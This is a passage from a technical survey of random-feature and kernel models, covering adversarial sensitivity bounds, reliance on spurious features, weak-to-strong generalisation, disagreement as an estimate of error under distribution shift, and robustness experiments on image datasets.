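- The labels contain independent noise.
- The width is much larger than both $n$ and $d$, by a few logarithmic factors.
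- $n\log^3n$ is much smaller than $d^{1.5}$.
- The activation is smooth, which allows tanh but not plain ReLU, and $\mu_1$ is not zero.

Increasing the width does not help. The ridgeless solution is linear in the labels, so its gradient at $x$ is $A(x)\,y$, where the matrix $A(x)$ does not depend on the labels.

1. The noise in $y$ points in a random direction, so $A(x)$ cannot cancel it. The sensitivity is at least $\tfrac\tau2\,\|x\|\,\|A(x)\|_F$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
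2. The matrix $A(x)$ is a product of two parts. One is an *interaction matrix*, which measures how the gradients of the features at $x$ line up with the features of the training inputs. The other is the inverse of the training kernel matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is at most of order $Nn/d$ when $n$ is at least $d$.
3. The interaction matrix has size $\mu_1^2N\sqrt{n/d}$.

Multiplying these together gives a lower bound of order

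$$\tau\,\sqrt d\cdot\frac{d}{Nn}\cdot\mu_1^2N\sqrt{\frac nd}=\tau\,\mu_1^2\,\frac{d}{\sqrt n}.$$

The width $N$ cancels because the interaction matrix and the kernel grow with it at the same rate. At $n=d$ the bound is of order $\sqrt n$, which agrees with Dohmatob. The bound weakens as $n$ grows, reaching $n^{1/6}$ at $n=d^{1.5}$, the upper end of the allowed range. The theorem states this worst-case value.

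The factor $n^{1/6}$ grows very slowly, from 3.4 at $n=1{,}600$ to 6.3 at $n=60{,}000$, and the constant in front is unknown. The theorem also doesn't cover the full MNIST training set, because its 60,000 images exceed $784^{1.5}$, which is about 22,000. For models of practical size, the evidence has to come from experiments.

Bombari and colleagues measured sensitivity on Gaussian data with $d=1{,}000$ and on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 400, 800 and 1,600 training examples. On the Gaussian data, sensitivity with tanh features levelled off as the width grew, while with $\sigma(u)=u^2$ it was much lower and kept falling. The two activations differed similarly on the images.

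The quadratic activation has $\mu_1=0$, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the proportional regime, a model with this activation also learns nothing from a linear target, which makes low sensitivity easy to achieve. The comparison between activations is therefore hard to interpret without the test error.

The fragility also depends on which exact fit training produces. The memorising solution from the calculation above fits the same labels with the same features as the ridgeless solution, but its gradient is only of order $\sqrt{n/N}$. Its sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{nd/N}$, which matches the law of robustness, at least while $N$ stays proportional to $n$ and $d$. Fixed features can therefore fit noisy labels smoothly, but this solution ignores the linear signal.

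### Lazy training

For lazily trained networks, Bombari and colleagues obtained the opposite result. They considered the NTK model of a two-layer network in which only the first layer moves. Its $N$ neurons come in pairs with equal starting weights and opposite output signs, so the network's output starts at exactly zero. The activation is even, meaning $\sigma(-u)=\sigma(u)$, and the model has $p=Nd$ parameters. If $N$ is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $d$, the sensitivity on a new input is at most of order

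$$\log N\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}=\log N\,\sqrt{\frac nN}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this matches the lower bound in Bubeck and Sellke's law. It also confirms an earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that two-layer networks can reach this bound, though with a slightly different measure of sensitivity. In simulations with $\sigma(u)=u^2$, the sensitivity kept falling as the network grew, while with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. The difference was still visible on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

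The even activation that allows this robustness also prevents the model from learning any linear function, because the NTK features at $x$ and $-x$ are identical and the model gives both inputs the same prediction. The theorem requires $N$ to be well above $n$ for low sensitivity but also limits $N$ to order $d$, so the training set must contain fewer examples than the input has dimensions. The lower bounds of Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that such a model also learns little of a generic quadratic target. It fits its training labels smoothly but may predict new ones no better than a constant would.

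Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, found that lazily trained ReLU networks are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. They assume unit-length inputs, standard normal initial first-layer weights, and output weights fixed at random signs. They call training lazy if no neuron's weight vector moves by more than a constant times $1/\sqrt N$. For any input, with high probability, one step of length of order $1/\sqrt d$ along the gradient then flips the sign of the output. So at least 90% of test inputs have a successful attack of about this size.

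The proof applies simultaneously to every network whose weights are close enough to their initial values, so it holds for any training algorithm that keeps them there, including adversarial training. At initialization, the network is a random function with output of order 1 and gradient of order $\sqrt d$. Lazy training changes the output by an amount of order 1 but leaves most of this gradient in place.

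Bombari and colleagues remove that random starting function by pairing neurons, and they cite earlier work showing that lazy training cannot give a robust model without this step. This step, together with the different activations and widths, explains how one lazy model can be robust and another fragile. A random-feature model trained from $a=0$ also has no random starting function, so its fragility must come from what it learns in training.

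Wang and colleagues require a width between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to unspecified constants. If those constants were 1, no width would satisfy both conditions for $d$ below about 3 million. The theorem therefore describes behavior at very large $d$, but they report that attacks of order $1/\sqrt d$ also work on trained two-layer networks of ordinary size. In the same experiments, robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values.

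### Untrained networks

Networks with entirely random weights have the same weakness. If the output weights $a$ in the ReLU random-feature model without the shift are drawn as standard normals, the output for an input of length $\sqrt d$ is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{1/2}$, and its gradient has length close to $\sqrt{1/2}$. Moving the input by about 1 in the right direction is usually enough to change the sign of the output. For $d=784$, this is 3.6% of the input's length.

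Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* that random convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, also have adversarial examples. Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks, at first only those with each layer narrower than the one before, and later those of any width.

The argument is simplest for a fully connected network with odd activations, $\sigma(-u)=-\sigma(u)$. Its output changes sign when the input does, so it is positive on half of the sphere and negative on the other half. In high dimension, almost every point on a sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it. The random first layer has no preferred direction, so a particular image is no safer than a random point. Daniely's theorem shows that, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2/32}$, some shift of relative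 length $t/\sqrt{d-2}$ flips the sign. The later layers, trained or not, need only be odd and independent of the first.

The guarantee is weak for small images. For a probability of 98%, the shift must be 43% of the input's length at $d=784$, but only 3.1% for a colour photograph of $224\times224$ pixels. The proof also does not show how to find the shift, whereas several earlier proofs show that gradient steps find it.

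These results show that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything from data. Because they concern random weights, they do not explain attacks on networks whose weights have moved far from their starting values.

### Comparing the sizes of the attacks

A standard normal input with 784 dimensions has a length of about 28, so an attack with $\varepsilon=1$ in the setting of Hassani and Javanmard changes it by about 3.6% of its length. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, this share shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension grows. The sensitivity results instead allow changes of a fixed share of the input's length, such as 10%, whatever the dimension.

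| Result | Attack length, relative to the input | At $d=784$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hassani and Javanmard, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $0.5/\sqrt d$ | 1.8% |
| Hassani and Javanmard, $\varepsilon=1$ | $1/\sqrt d$ | 3.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | order $1/\sqrt d$ | 3.6% times an unknown constant |
| Daniely, probability 98% | $12/\sqrt{d-2}$ | 43% |
| Bubeck and Sellke; Dohmatob; Bombari and colleagues | any fixed fraction | for example 10% |

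Robustness on the larger scale is very demanding. In Hassani and Javanmard's problem, the true function has a gradient of length 1 on inputs of length $\sqrt d$, so its sensitivity is $\sqrt d$, or 28 for $d=784$, and a 10% attack can change its value by 2.8 standard deviations. Even the true function is therefore fragile by the standard of bounded sensitivity, and only a model that ignores most of the linear signal can meet this standard. A model can thus count as fragile on the larger scale and still have low adversarial risk on the smaller one.

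Hassani and Javanmard compare their result with the law of robustness in a similar way. They cite earlier work showing that, on data that satisfy isoperimetry, attacks much longer than order $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length defeat every model. A model can withstand attacks of order $1/\sqrt d$ even if its sensitivity is of order $\sqrt d$. The law's lower bound for random features, $\sqrt{nd/N}$, falls to that order once $N$ is of order $n$, so for attacks of this size the law requires roughly one feature per training example rather than $d$.

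The law also applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. A model that does not fit the noise can be smooth with far fewer parameters, so the best adversarially trained model can have $N$ below $n$ without contradicting the law. Whether width helps a network that trains its first layer is a separate question, because such a network can also change its features.

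## Theory of misleading cues and imperfect training labels

Under covariate shift, the rule that links an input to its label stays the same. In other cases, part of the input predicts the label in the training data but not later. Photographs of boats usually have blue backgrounds, so a model may learn to label any photograph with a blue background "boat". The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the label, here the boat, and a *spurious feature* is a part that tends to appear with the core feature, here the blue background. Training labels can also be misleading if a weaker model produced them. Theorists have used random-feature models to study both problems.

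### Reliance on a spurious feature

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, split the input into a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$, with $d/2$ numbers each. The two are jointly Gaussian and correlated. The label is $\theta\cdot c$ plus noise, with $\|\theta\|=1$, so $s$ has no influence on it. To measure how much a fitted model $f$ uses $s$ anyway, they keep $s$, swap in the core feature $\tilde c$ of an unrelated example, and compute

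$$\mathcal C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde c,s),\,y\big),$$

where $y$ is the original label. For an image, this means pasting a truck over the boat and checking whether the blue background still pushes the output towards "boat". If the model ignores $s$, then $\mathcal C=0$. When the output and the target both have mean zero and variance 1, the squared error on swapped inputs is at least $2-2\sqrt{1-\mathcal C^2}$, which is 0.4 for $\mathcal C=0.6$.

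The label depends only on $c$ both before and after the swap, so this is formally still a covariate shift. However, the ranking into easy and hard shifts does not apply, because it assumes that the labels favour no input direction, and here they do not depend on half of the input.

With $n>d$ and no ridge penalty, linear regression does not rely on $s$, because its coefficients equal the true ones plus an error from label noise that averages to zero. With a ridge penalty, it does rely on $s$. For example, if a core coordinate and a spurious coordinate were identical, the coefficients $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ would give the same predictions, but the penalty would be smaller for the second pair, whose squares sum to $\tfrac12$ instead of 1.

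Bombari and Mondelli calculated the size of this effect when $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. It depends on the input covariance and on the cut-off $q$ from the theory of covariate shift, which here solves $q=\ell+(d/n)A$, where $\ell$ is the ridge penalty per training example. Suppose each core coordinate has variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ with one spurious coordinate of variance $v$, and nothing else is correlated. Their formula then reduces to

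$$\mathcal C=\frac{\rho^2v}{1+v+q+v(1-\rho^2)/q}.$$

For $\rho=0.8$ and $v=1$, the reliance is 0.02 at $q=0.01$, 0.11 at $q=0.1$, 0.20 at $q=0.6$ and 0.09 at $q=5$. It first rises because the penalty moves weight from the core feature to the spurious one, then falls because a heavy penalty shrinks the whole output.

The relative simplicity of the two features depends on $v$. At $q=0.6$, raising $v$ from 1 to 4 increases the reliance from 0.20 to 0.32, because a feature with a large variance needs only a small coefficient to affect the output. More generally, Bombari and Mondelli link simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's covariance. The pixels of a plain background vary together, so most of their variance lies in a few directions. When Bombari and Mondelli spread the background's variance more evenly over directions in CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, the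 fitted models' reliance on the background fell.

Tuning the penalty on ordinary held-out data does not remove the model's reliance on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, if the core coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance and $n$ is sufficiently larger than $d$, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. The spurious feature helps predict the label as long as the correlation lasts. At $q=0.6$ in the example, the average coefficients are 0.5 on a core coordinate and 0.25 on its spurious partner. A model with these coefficients has a squared error of 0.11 on inputs like the training inputs and 0.31 when the two features are independent.

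### What width adds

Width affects reliance on the spurious feature because very wide random-feature models have a built-in ridge penalty of $\mu_2^2/\mu_1^2$. Earlier results showed only that such models match linear ridge regression in average error, which does not determine $\mathcal C$. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the predictions on each new input also match when $N$ is much larger than $n$. With $\lambda=0$, the built-in penalty gives $\ell=(d/n)\,\mu_2^2/\mu_1^2$, so a very wide model relies on the spurious feature where ordinary least squares would not. In the example above with $d=800$ and $n=2{,}000$, the formula gives a reliance of about 0.16 for ReLU, 0.07 for tanh, and 0.01 for a nearly linear activation with $\mu_2^2/\mu_1^2=0.01$. The proof assumes $\sigma(-u)=-\sigma(u)$, which excludes ReLU, but Bombari and Mondelli expect the result to extend. Their simulations at the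 same $d$ and $n$ showed clear reliance with tanh and almost none with a nearly linear activation. Two-layer networks with trained weights also relied substantially on the spurious feature, even with almost no ridge penalty.

This theorem covers only very wide models, but the argument behind the linear relation between in- and out-of-distribution errors gives a partial result for narrower ones. Above $N=n$, width does not change the ridgeless prediction averaged over $W$. Because $\mathcal C$ is linear in the prediction, the average reliance on the background does not change either. Extra width reduces only the variation between models.

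### Larger models and minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger models did worse on examples where relying on a spurious feature gives the wrong label. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, the task is to classify the bird in a picture as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Sagawa and colleagues passed the outputs of a pretrained image network through random ReLU features and fitted the output weights by logistic regression. They grouped the pictures by bird and background and recorded the error on the group with the highest error. To help small groups, they weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data.

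The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 random features. Models wide enough to fit every training label had a worst-group error of 42.4% at best, although their average error was lower. Trained networks showed the same pattern on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60% as the network widened.

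Counting the examples that each feature gets wrong explains the pattern. Sagawa and colleagues also used synthetic data with 3,000 examples, 10% of them from the minority groups. A model that uses the spurious feature gets about 300 minority examples wrong. The core feature is much noisier, and even a model that makes the best use of it gets about 480 examples wrong, or 16% of the total. To fit every label, a model has to memorise the examples its feature gets wrong, which takes larger weights. The solution with the smallest norm therefore uses the spurious feature, which leaves fewer examples to memorise. With equal group sizes, the spurious feature would get 1,500 examples wrong, and the smallest-norm solution would use the core feature. In simulations with equal groups, increasing the width lowered the worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for linear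 models with added noise coordinates.

These results are consistent with the benefit of width under covariate shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared ridgeless models above $N=n$ on a target without a misleading cue, where extra width removes error due to the random weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared such wide models with models too small to fit all the training labels, and found that weighting the examples works only for the small ones. Once a model can separate the training classes perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the same classifier however the examples are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues found a high worst-group error at every size when the examples were not weighted, so width does harm here mainly by making weighting ineffective.

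Discarding majority examples until the groups are the same size does work for wide models. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the data, but the worst-group error of a wide network fell to 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with weighted examples.

Results for unweighted regression support this reading. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, gave two groups the same distribution of inputs but different linear rules. Under their exact formulas for ridgeless random features, minority error falls or stays level as $N$ grows beyond $n$, but it can still be very high. If 80% of examples follow the exact opposite of the minority's rule $\beta_0$, a model with plentiful data learns $0.2\beta_0-0.8\beta_0=-0.6\beta_0$. Its error on the minority is then $1.6^2=2.56$ times the variance of the signal, much worse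 than predicting zero. In the paper's classification simulations, however, wider models had higher minority error when the two rules pointed in broadly opposite directions.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) calculated the gap in error between two groups for models with linear random features. One model trained on both groups can have a larger gap than two models trained separately, one for each group, even when the groups are equally large. Adding features does not always close the gap, but an intermediate ridge penalty or training time can reduce it.

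### How a student can beat its teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2 and found that the student outperformed its teacher. They named this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that two random-feature models of different widths are enough to produce it.

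The teacher has a limited number of features, $N_T$, and the best possible output weights for unlimited correctly labelled data, so all its error comes from its limited width. The much wider student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, using gradient descent from zero with early stopping.

Let the target $f_*$ have mean square 1, and let the teacher's error be $\varepsilon$. A least-squares fit leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the teacher's output has the form

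$$f_T=(1-\varepsilon)f_*+r,\qquad \|r\|^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon),$$

with $r$ uncorrelated with $f_*$. The teacher's error has two parts. It shrinks the target slightly, which costs $\varepsilon^2$, and it adds an unrelated function $r$, which costs almost all the rest. A student that copied the target's part and ignored $r$ would have an error of only $\varepsilon^2$.

Early stopping comes close to this. On inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a very wide student learns low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones. The remainder $r$ lies mostly in degrees near the limit of what the teacher can represent. If the target has a lower degree, training can stop after the student has learned the target but before it has copied $r$. With unlimited training, the student copies $r$ too and ends with the teacher's error.

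The student's squared error cannot be much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$. Because the student starts from zero, it can only shrink the components of the teacher's output, which has root mean square $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. The student's root-mean-square error is therefore at least $1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\ge\varepsilon/2$, so its squared error is at least $\varepsilon^2/4$. Medvedev and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order.

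### What "quadratic" improvement means

The improvement is quadratic if the student's error is of the same order as the square of the teacher's error as $d$ grows, with both errors measured as fractions of the target's mean square. If the teacher's error is 1%, the student's is about 0.01%, up to a constant factor. "Quadratic" refers to the exponent relating the two errors, not to the degree of the target.

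Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that ReLU features achieve this rate. Their target is a polynomial of fixed degree $k$ with no lower-degree part, where $k$ is 1 or even. If $N_T=d^\alpha$ with $\alpha>k$, the teacher's error is of order $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$ and the best student's is of order $d^{-2(\alpha-k)}$. With $k=2$, $d=100$ and a million teacher features, these errors are 1/100 and 1/10,000, up to constants. The teacher would need about 100 million features to match the student's error.

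Targets that mix degrees can lose some or all of the gain, as three of their examples show.

| Target | Teacher features | Teacher error | Best student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 only | $d^3$ | $d^{-1}$ | $d^{-2}$ |
| Degree 2, plus a degree-4 part of mean square about $d^{-1}$ | $d^3$ | $d^{-1}$ | $d^{-1}$ |
| Degree 2, plus a degree-4 part of mean square about $d^{-5}$ | $d^5$ | $d^{-3}$ | $d^{-5}$ |

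With $d^3$ features, the teacher cannot represent the degree-4 part, so its labels carry almost no information about that part and no stopping time helps. With $d^5$ features, the teacher can represent it, but a student that stops early misses the degree-4 part, and one that continues copies the teacher's degree-4 errors. The student's error therefore falls to the teacher's error raised to the power $5/3$, instead of its square.

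Oliveira and Paquette assume unlimited data and an infinitely wide student. Their theorems concern deterministic formulas for the two errors. Their conclusions about actual ReLU networks depend on a form of Gaussian equivalence that they assume without proof, though simulations with $d$ between 8 and 28 follow the formulas closely.

The limit of $\varepsilon^2$ applies to squared error. Shrinking a function does not change its sign, so a classifier that removed $r$ would make no mistakes. In a different model of classification, Wu and Sahai found that a student can approach perfect accuracy even when its teacher's labels are close to random guesses.

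### Error rates with limited data

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, studied ridge regression with a teacher trained on $n$ noisy examples and a student trained on a finite set of new inputs labelled by the teacher. They asked how fast each model's error falls as a power of $n$ when the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients also follow power laws.

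If the teacher has the best width and penalty, no student's error can fall with a higher power of the number of examples $n$ than the teacher's does. A student can improve much more on a teacher whose error comes mainly from fitting label noise. Suppose the $k$-th eigenvalue is $k^{-2}$ and the $k$-th squared coefficient of the target is $k^{-3}$. The best possible error is then of order $n^{-2/3}$. The error of a very wide teacher with too small a penalty does not fall with $n$, yet a student trained only on that teacher's labels can reach $n^{-2/3}$. Going from a thousand examples to a million would then cut the student's error by a factor of 100.

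This student does not have to be larger than the teacher. It needs at least about as many inputs as the teacher had, but about $n^{1/3}$ features are enough, or 100 for a million examples. Its small width provides the regularisation that the teacher lacked. When the teacher's error comes mainly from bias, which in this analysis includes the error due to limited width, the student can improve the exponent only if it is wider than the teacher and the target is smooth enough. This improvement is possible even if the teacher's training labels contain no noise. The teacher of Medvedev and colleagues has optimal output weights but a fixed, limited width, so their result is compatible with the finding that no student beats a fully tuned teacher's exponent.

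### When the student learns features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that trains its first layer. The student is a two-layer ReLU convolutional network, and the teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies one filter to every patch of an image. Each image has two patches with signals about its label and one patch of noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given label, but a hard signal appears with either a plus or a minus sign, so it averages to zero and a linear filter cannot use it. The teacher is therefore right only half the time on images with hard signals alone, while a ReLU network can use one filter for each sign and classify every image correctly.

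The student can learn the hard signal from images that contain both signals, because the teacher uses the easy signal to label most of them correctly. Oh and colleagues assume that such images are much more common than images with only hard signals. The student can therefore learn something that its teacher could not represent, which the random-feature student in the table could not do. This difference arises at least partly because the two signals occur together here, whereas the degree-2 and degree-4 parts of the target are uncorrelated. The same kind of co-occurrence also leads a model to mistake blue water for a boat.

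The amount of data determines how the student handles the teacher's wrong labels. When data are scarce, the student fits all the wrong labels by memorising the noise patches. Even then, its test error is close to zero if the dataset is large enough, but otherwise the memorised noise ruins its predictions. When data are abundant, the student reaches nearly zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the wrong labels. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, continuing to train until the student fitted every label brought its test error back up to about the teacher's level.

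## Experiments with random-feature models on image data

Most exact results on random features assume Gaussian inputs and a linear target, and images satisfy neither assumption. Two groups kept the features fixed and ran the models on images. Lee and colleagues wanted to estimate error under distribution shift without labels, and Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, measured robustness to attacks.

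### Disagreement as a substitute for labels

A hospital that adopts a tumour detector trained elsewhere may have thousands of its own slides but almost no labels for them. It cannot measure the detector's error directly, but it can train a second detector and measure how much the two differ on the unlabelled slides. Other researchers had found that, for deep networks, disagreement and error often follow the same straight line when their values on shifted data are plotted against their values on unshifted data. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens with random features.

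They define the disagreement of two fitted models as the mean squared difference between their predictions,

$$\mathrm{Dis}=\mathbb E\big[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2\big].$$

Its value depends on what the two models have in common:

- *Independent disagreement*: different training sets and different random weights $W$.
- *Shared-sample disagreement*: the same training set, different weights.
- *Shared-weight disagreement*: different training sets, the same weights.

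Lee and colleagues proved that, for ridgeless models with $N>n$, independent and shared-sample disagreement each follow an exact straight line as the width varies, with the same slope as the line for error. Shared-weight disagreement does not follow a line, and none of the three does when $N<n$.

The derivation of the error line in the theory of covariate shift also explains most of this. Two models with the same training data share the prediction of the infinitely wide model and differ only in the mean-zero errors due to $W$. Their disagreement is therefore twice the part of the test error that comes from the random weights:

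$$E(N)=E(\infty)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Dis}_{\text{shared-sample}}(N).$$

As the width grows, the disagreement goes to zero on both distributions, so its line passes through the origin. The error remains above zero because of the $E(\infty)$ term. Independent disagreement is twice the total variance, including the part due to the choice of training data, and the intercept of its line differs from the other two.

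The intercepts matter when disagreement is used to predict error under shift. In the earlier worked example with the hard shift, all three lines have slope 1.14, but the intercepts are 0 for shared-sample disagreement, 0.014 for independent disagreement and 0.038 for error. Multiplying the in-distribution error by the slope measured from shared-sample disagreement gives a predicted error of 0.47 at $N=2n$, when the true error under the shift is 0.51. For a very wide model it gives 0.12 instead of 0.16, about a quarter too low. Unlabelled data are enough to find the slope, but finding the intercept requires some labels. In this theory, the shifted error of a single model at one width would fix the line for every width above $n$.

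Shared-weight disagreement behaves differently because two models with the same $W$ share some of the error that $W$ causes. It equals independent disagreement minus this shared part. In the worked example, the shared part depends on the width through $n/(N-0.26n)$ instead of $n/(N-n)$, and the hard shift multiplies it by 1.09 instead of 1.14. Because the two terms change with width at different rates and respond differently to the shift, their difference does not trace a straight line.

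A positive ridge penalty causes a departure from the ridgeless line. Lee and colleagues bound this departure, and their bound grows with the penalty and is loosest near $N=n$. The departure vanishes at infinite width for shared-sample disagreement, but it remains for independent disagreement and error because the penalty also changes the predictions of the infinitely wide model.

### The lines on photographs and tissue slides

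Lee and colleagues then fitted ReLU random-feature models without a penalty to $n=1{,}000$ colour images of $32\times32$ pixels, so $d=3{,}072$. They varied the width from 3,000 to 49,000 and used three pairs of datasets.

- *CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C.* The shifted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage such as fog or snow, at five levels of severity. The task is to tell two classes apart.
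- *Tiny ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet-C.* The damage is of the same kind. Lee and colleagues grouped 20 of the 200 classes into two sets of ten and shrank the images.
- *Camelyon17.* The images show tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumour cells. The model trains on slides from one hospital and faces slides from another.

They computed the theoretical slope from the covariances of the two sets of images, without labels. Shared-sample disagreement followed a straight line on all three pairs, broadly as the theory predicts, even though the inputs are not Gaussian and the labels are not a linear function of the pixels.

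Error was less regular, with no clear linear trend on Tiny ImageNet-C and Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to *concept shift*, a change in the relation between image and label, which affects error but not disagreement.

That explanation is probably incomplete. The equation $E(N)=E(\infty)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Dis}$ holds for any labels, as long as the prediction averaged over $W$ does not depend on the width. Changing the labels changes $E(\infty)$, which moves the error line up or down, but the line should stay straight with the same slope. At least two other explanations are possible. On real images, the average prediction may change with width because the Gaussian approximation behind the derivation is not exact. Individual draws of $W$ also scatter around the line, and this scatter is larger when the predictions are far from the labels, as they are after a concept shift.

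Whatever the cause, the error line on Camelyon17 was not straight even though the disagreement line was, so a hospital could not safely infer its detector's error from a straight disagreement line.

### Measuring robustness on images

Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines with either the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ or the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|/\sigma)$, where the length scale $\sigma$ sets how far apart two images can be and still count as similar. They used squared loss (kernel ridge regression), logistic loss (kernel logistic regression) or hinge loss (support vector machines). Their random-feature classifiers approximate the same kernels with a finite number of random sinusoids, following Rahimi and Recht. They compared these models with fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet and the much larger WideResNet-28-10.

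The image datasets QMNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothes) contain small greyscale pictures, and SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 contain colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues also used three tables of records about people, bank customers and websites.

In most of the comparisons below, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attack with $\varepsilon=40/255$ can change every pixel by up to 16% of the full range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack.

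The attacks follow the gradient of the loss for up to 100 steps. They can fail for a bad reason: the gradient may point in useless directions even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. To detect it, Yadav and colleagues ran a second attack, SPSA, that never computes a gradient:

1. Pick a random pattern of small increases and decreases across all the pixels.
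2. Evaluate the loss at the image plus the pattern and at the image minus the pattern.
3. Average 16 or 32 such comparisons to estimate which way the loss rises, and move the image that way.

This estimate is noisy, so SPSA should do less damage than a gradient attack. If it does more, the gradients are misleading.

By this test, only the random-feature classifiers for the Laplacian kernel had misleading gradients. But passing the test is weak evidence of robustness, because SPSA is a weak attack. On KMNIST at $\varepsilon=40/255$, Laplacian kernel ridge regression had 61% accuracy under SPSA and 14% under the gradient attack. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they consider this unlikely.

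### Kernel machines against neural networks

Kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the attacks grew stronger. Their results under gradient attack on FashionMNIST, in per cent, include these:

| Model | Clean | $\varepsilon=8/255$ | $\varepsilon=20/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian random features, $N=50{,}000$, logistic-type loss | 89.7 | 42.9 | 6.9 |
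| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 |
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 |

The gap between LeNet and Laplacian kernel ridge regression is 39 points at $8/255$, although their clean accuracies are almost equal.

On one pair of FashionMNIST classes at $\varepsilon=20/255$, Gaussian kernel logistic regression was 70 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained fully connected network. On KMNIST at $\varepsilon=40/255$, it kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. Yadav and colleagues also estimated the size of the smallest successful attack on each of 423 test images. For the median image, the estimate for kernel logistic regression was nearly twice that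 for the adversarially trained networks.

Several details weaken this comparison. The networks were trained against attacks of $16/255$, but the test attack was $40/255$, two and a half times as strong, and training at that strength might have helped them. Yadav and colleagues report that Gaussian kernel logistic regression passed the SPSA check on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, but they give no SPSA results for it on KMNIST. Their figures also vary between comparisons. The Gaussian support vector machine has 16.2% accuracy at this attack strength in one comparison and 3.9% in another.

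Gaussian kernel logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost every other model. On FashionMNIST it reached 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet. The kernel alone does not explain its robustness, because the same kernel with squared loss kept only 12.5% in the KMNIST test. The two versions also differ in training procedure and tuning, so the source of the gap is unclear.

The advantage shrinks on harder images. On SVHN, Laplacian kernel ridge regression was about as robust as a fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 points on four of them, but LeNet was more robust to attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

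The tuning experiments suggest that smoother kernels are less robust. On three of four image datasets, robust accuracy fell as the kernel became smoother. With the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under strong attacks. The ridge penalty had little effect until it was large enough to reduce clean accuracy too.

### Adding random features

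A kernel machine is the infinite-width limit of a random-feature classifier, so its robustness suggests that adding features should make the classifier more robust. Yadav and colleagues raised the number of features for the Gaussian kernel from 10,000 to 60,000 on the ten-class tasks, and robust accuracy increased steadily with either squared or cross-entropy loss (the multi-class form of logistic loss). This held under both the gradient attack and SPSA. With enough features, these classifiers were often more robust than LeNet and fully connected networks.

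For the Laplacian classifiers trained with squared loss, clean accuracy rose with width but robust accuracy fluctuated. With cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy also rose with width, but the gradient attack greatly overestimated it. On KMNIST with 50,000 features and $\varepsilon=8/255$, accuracy was 84.6% under the gradient attack but 30.1% under SPSA. At $\varepsilon=20/255$, accuracy under SPSA was 8.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

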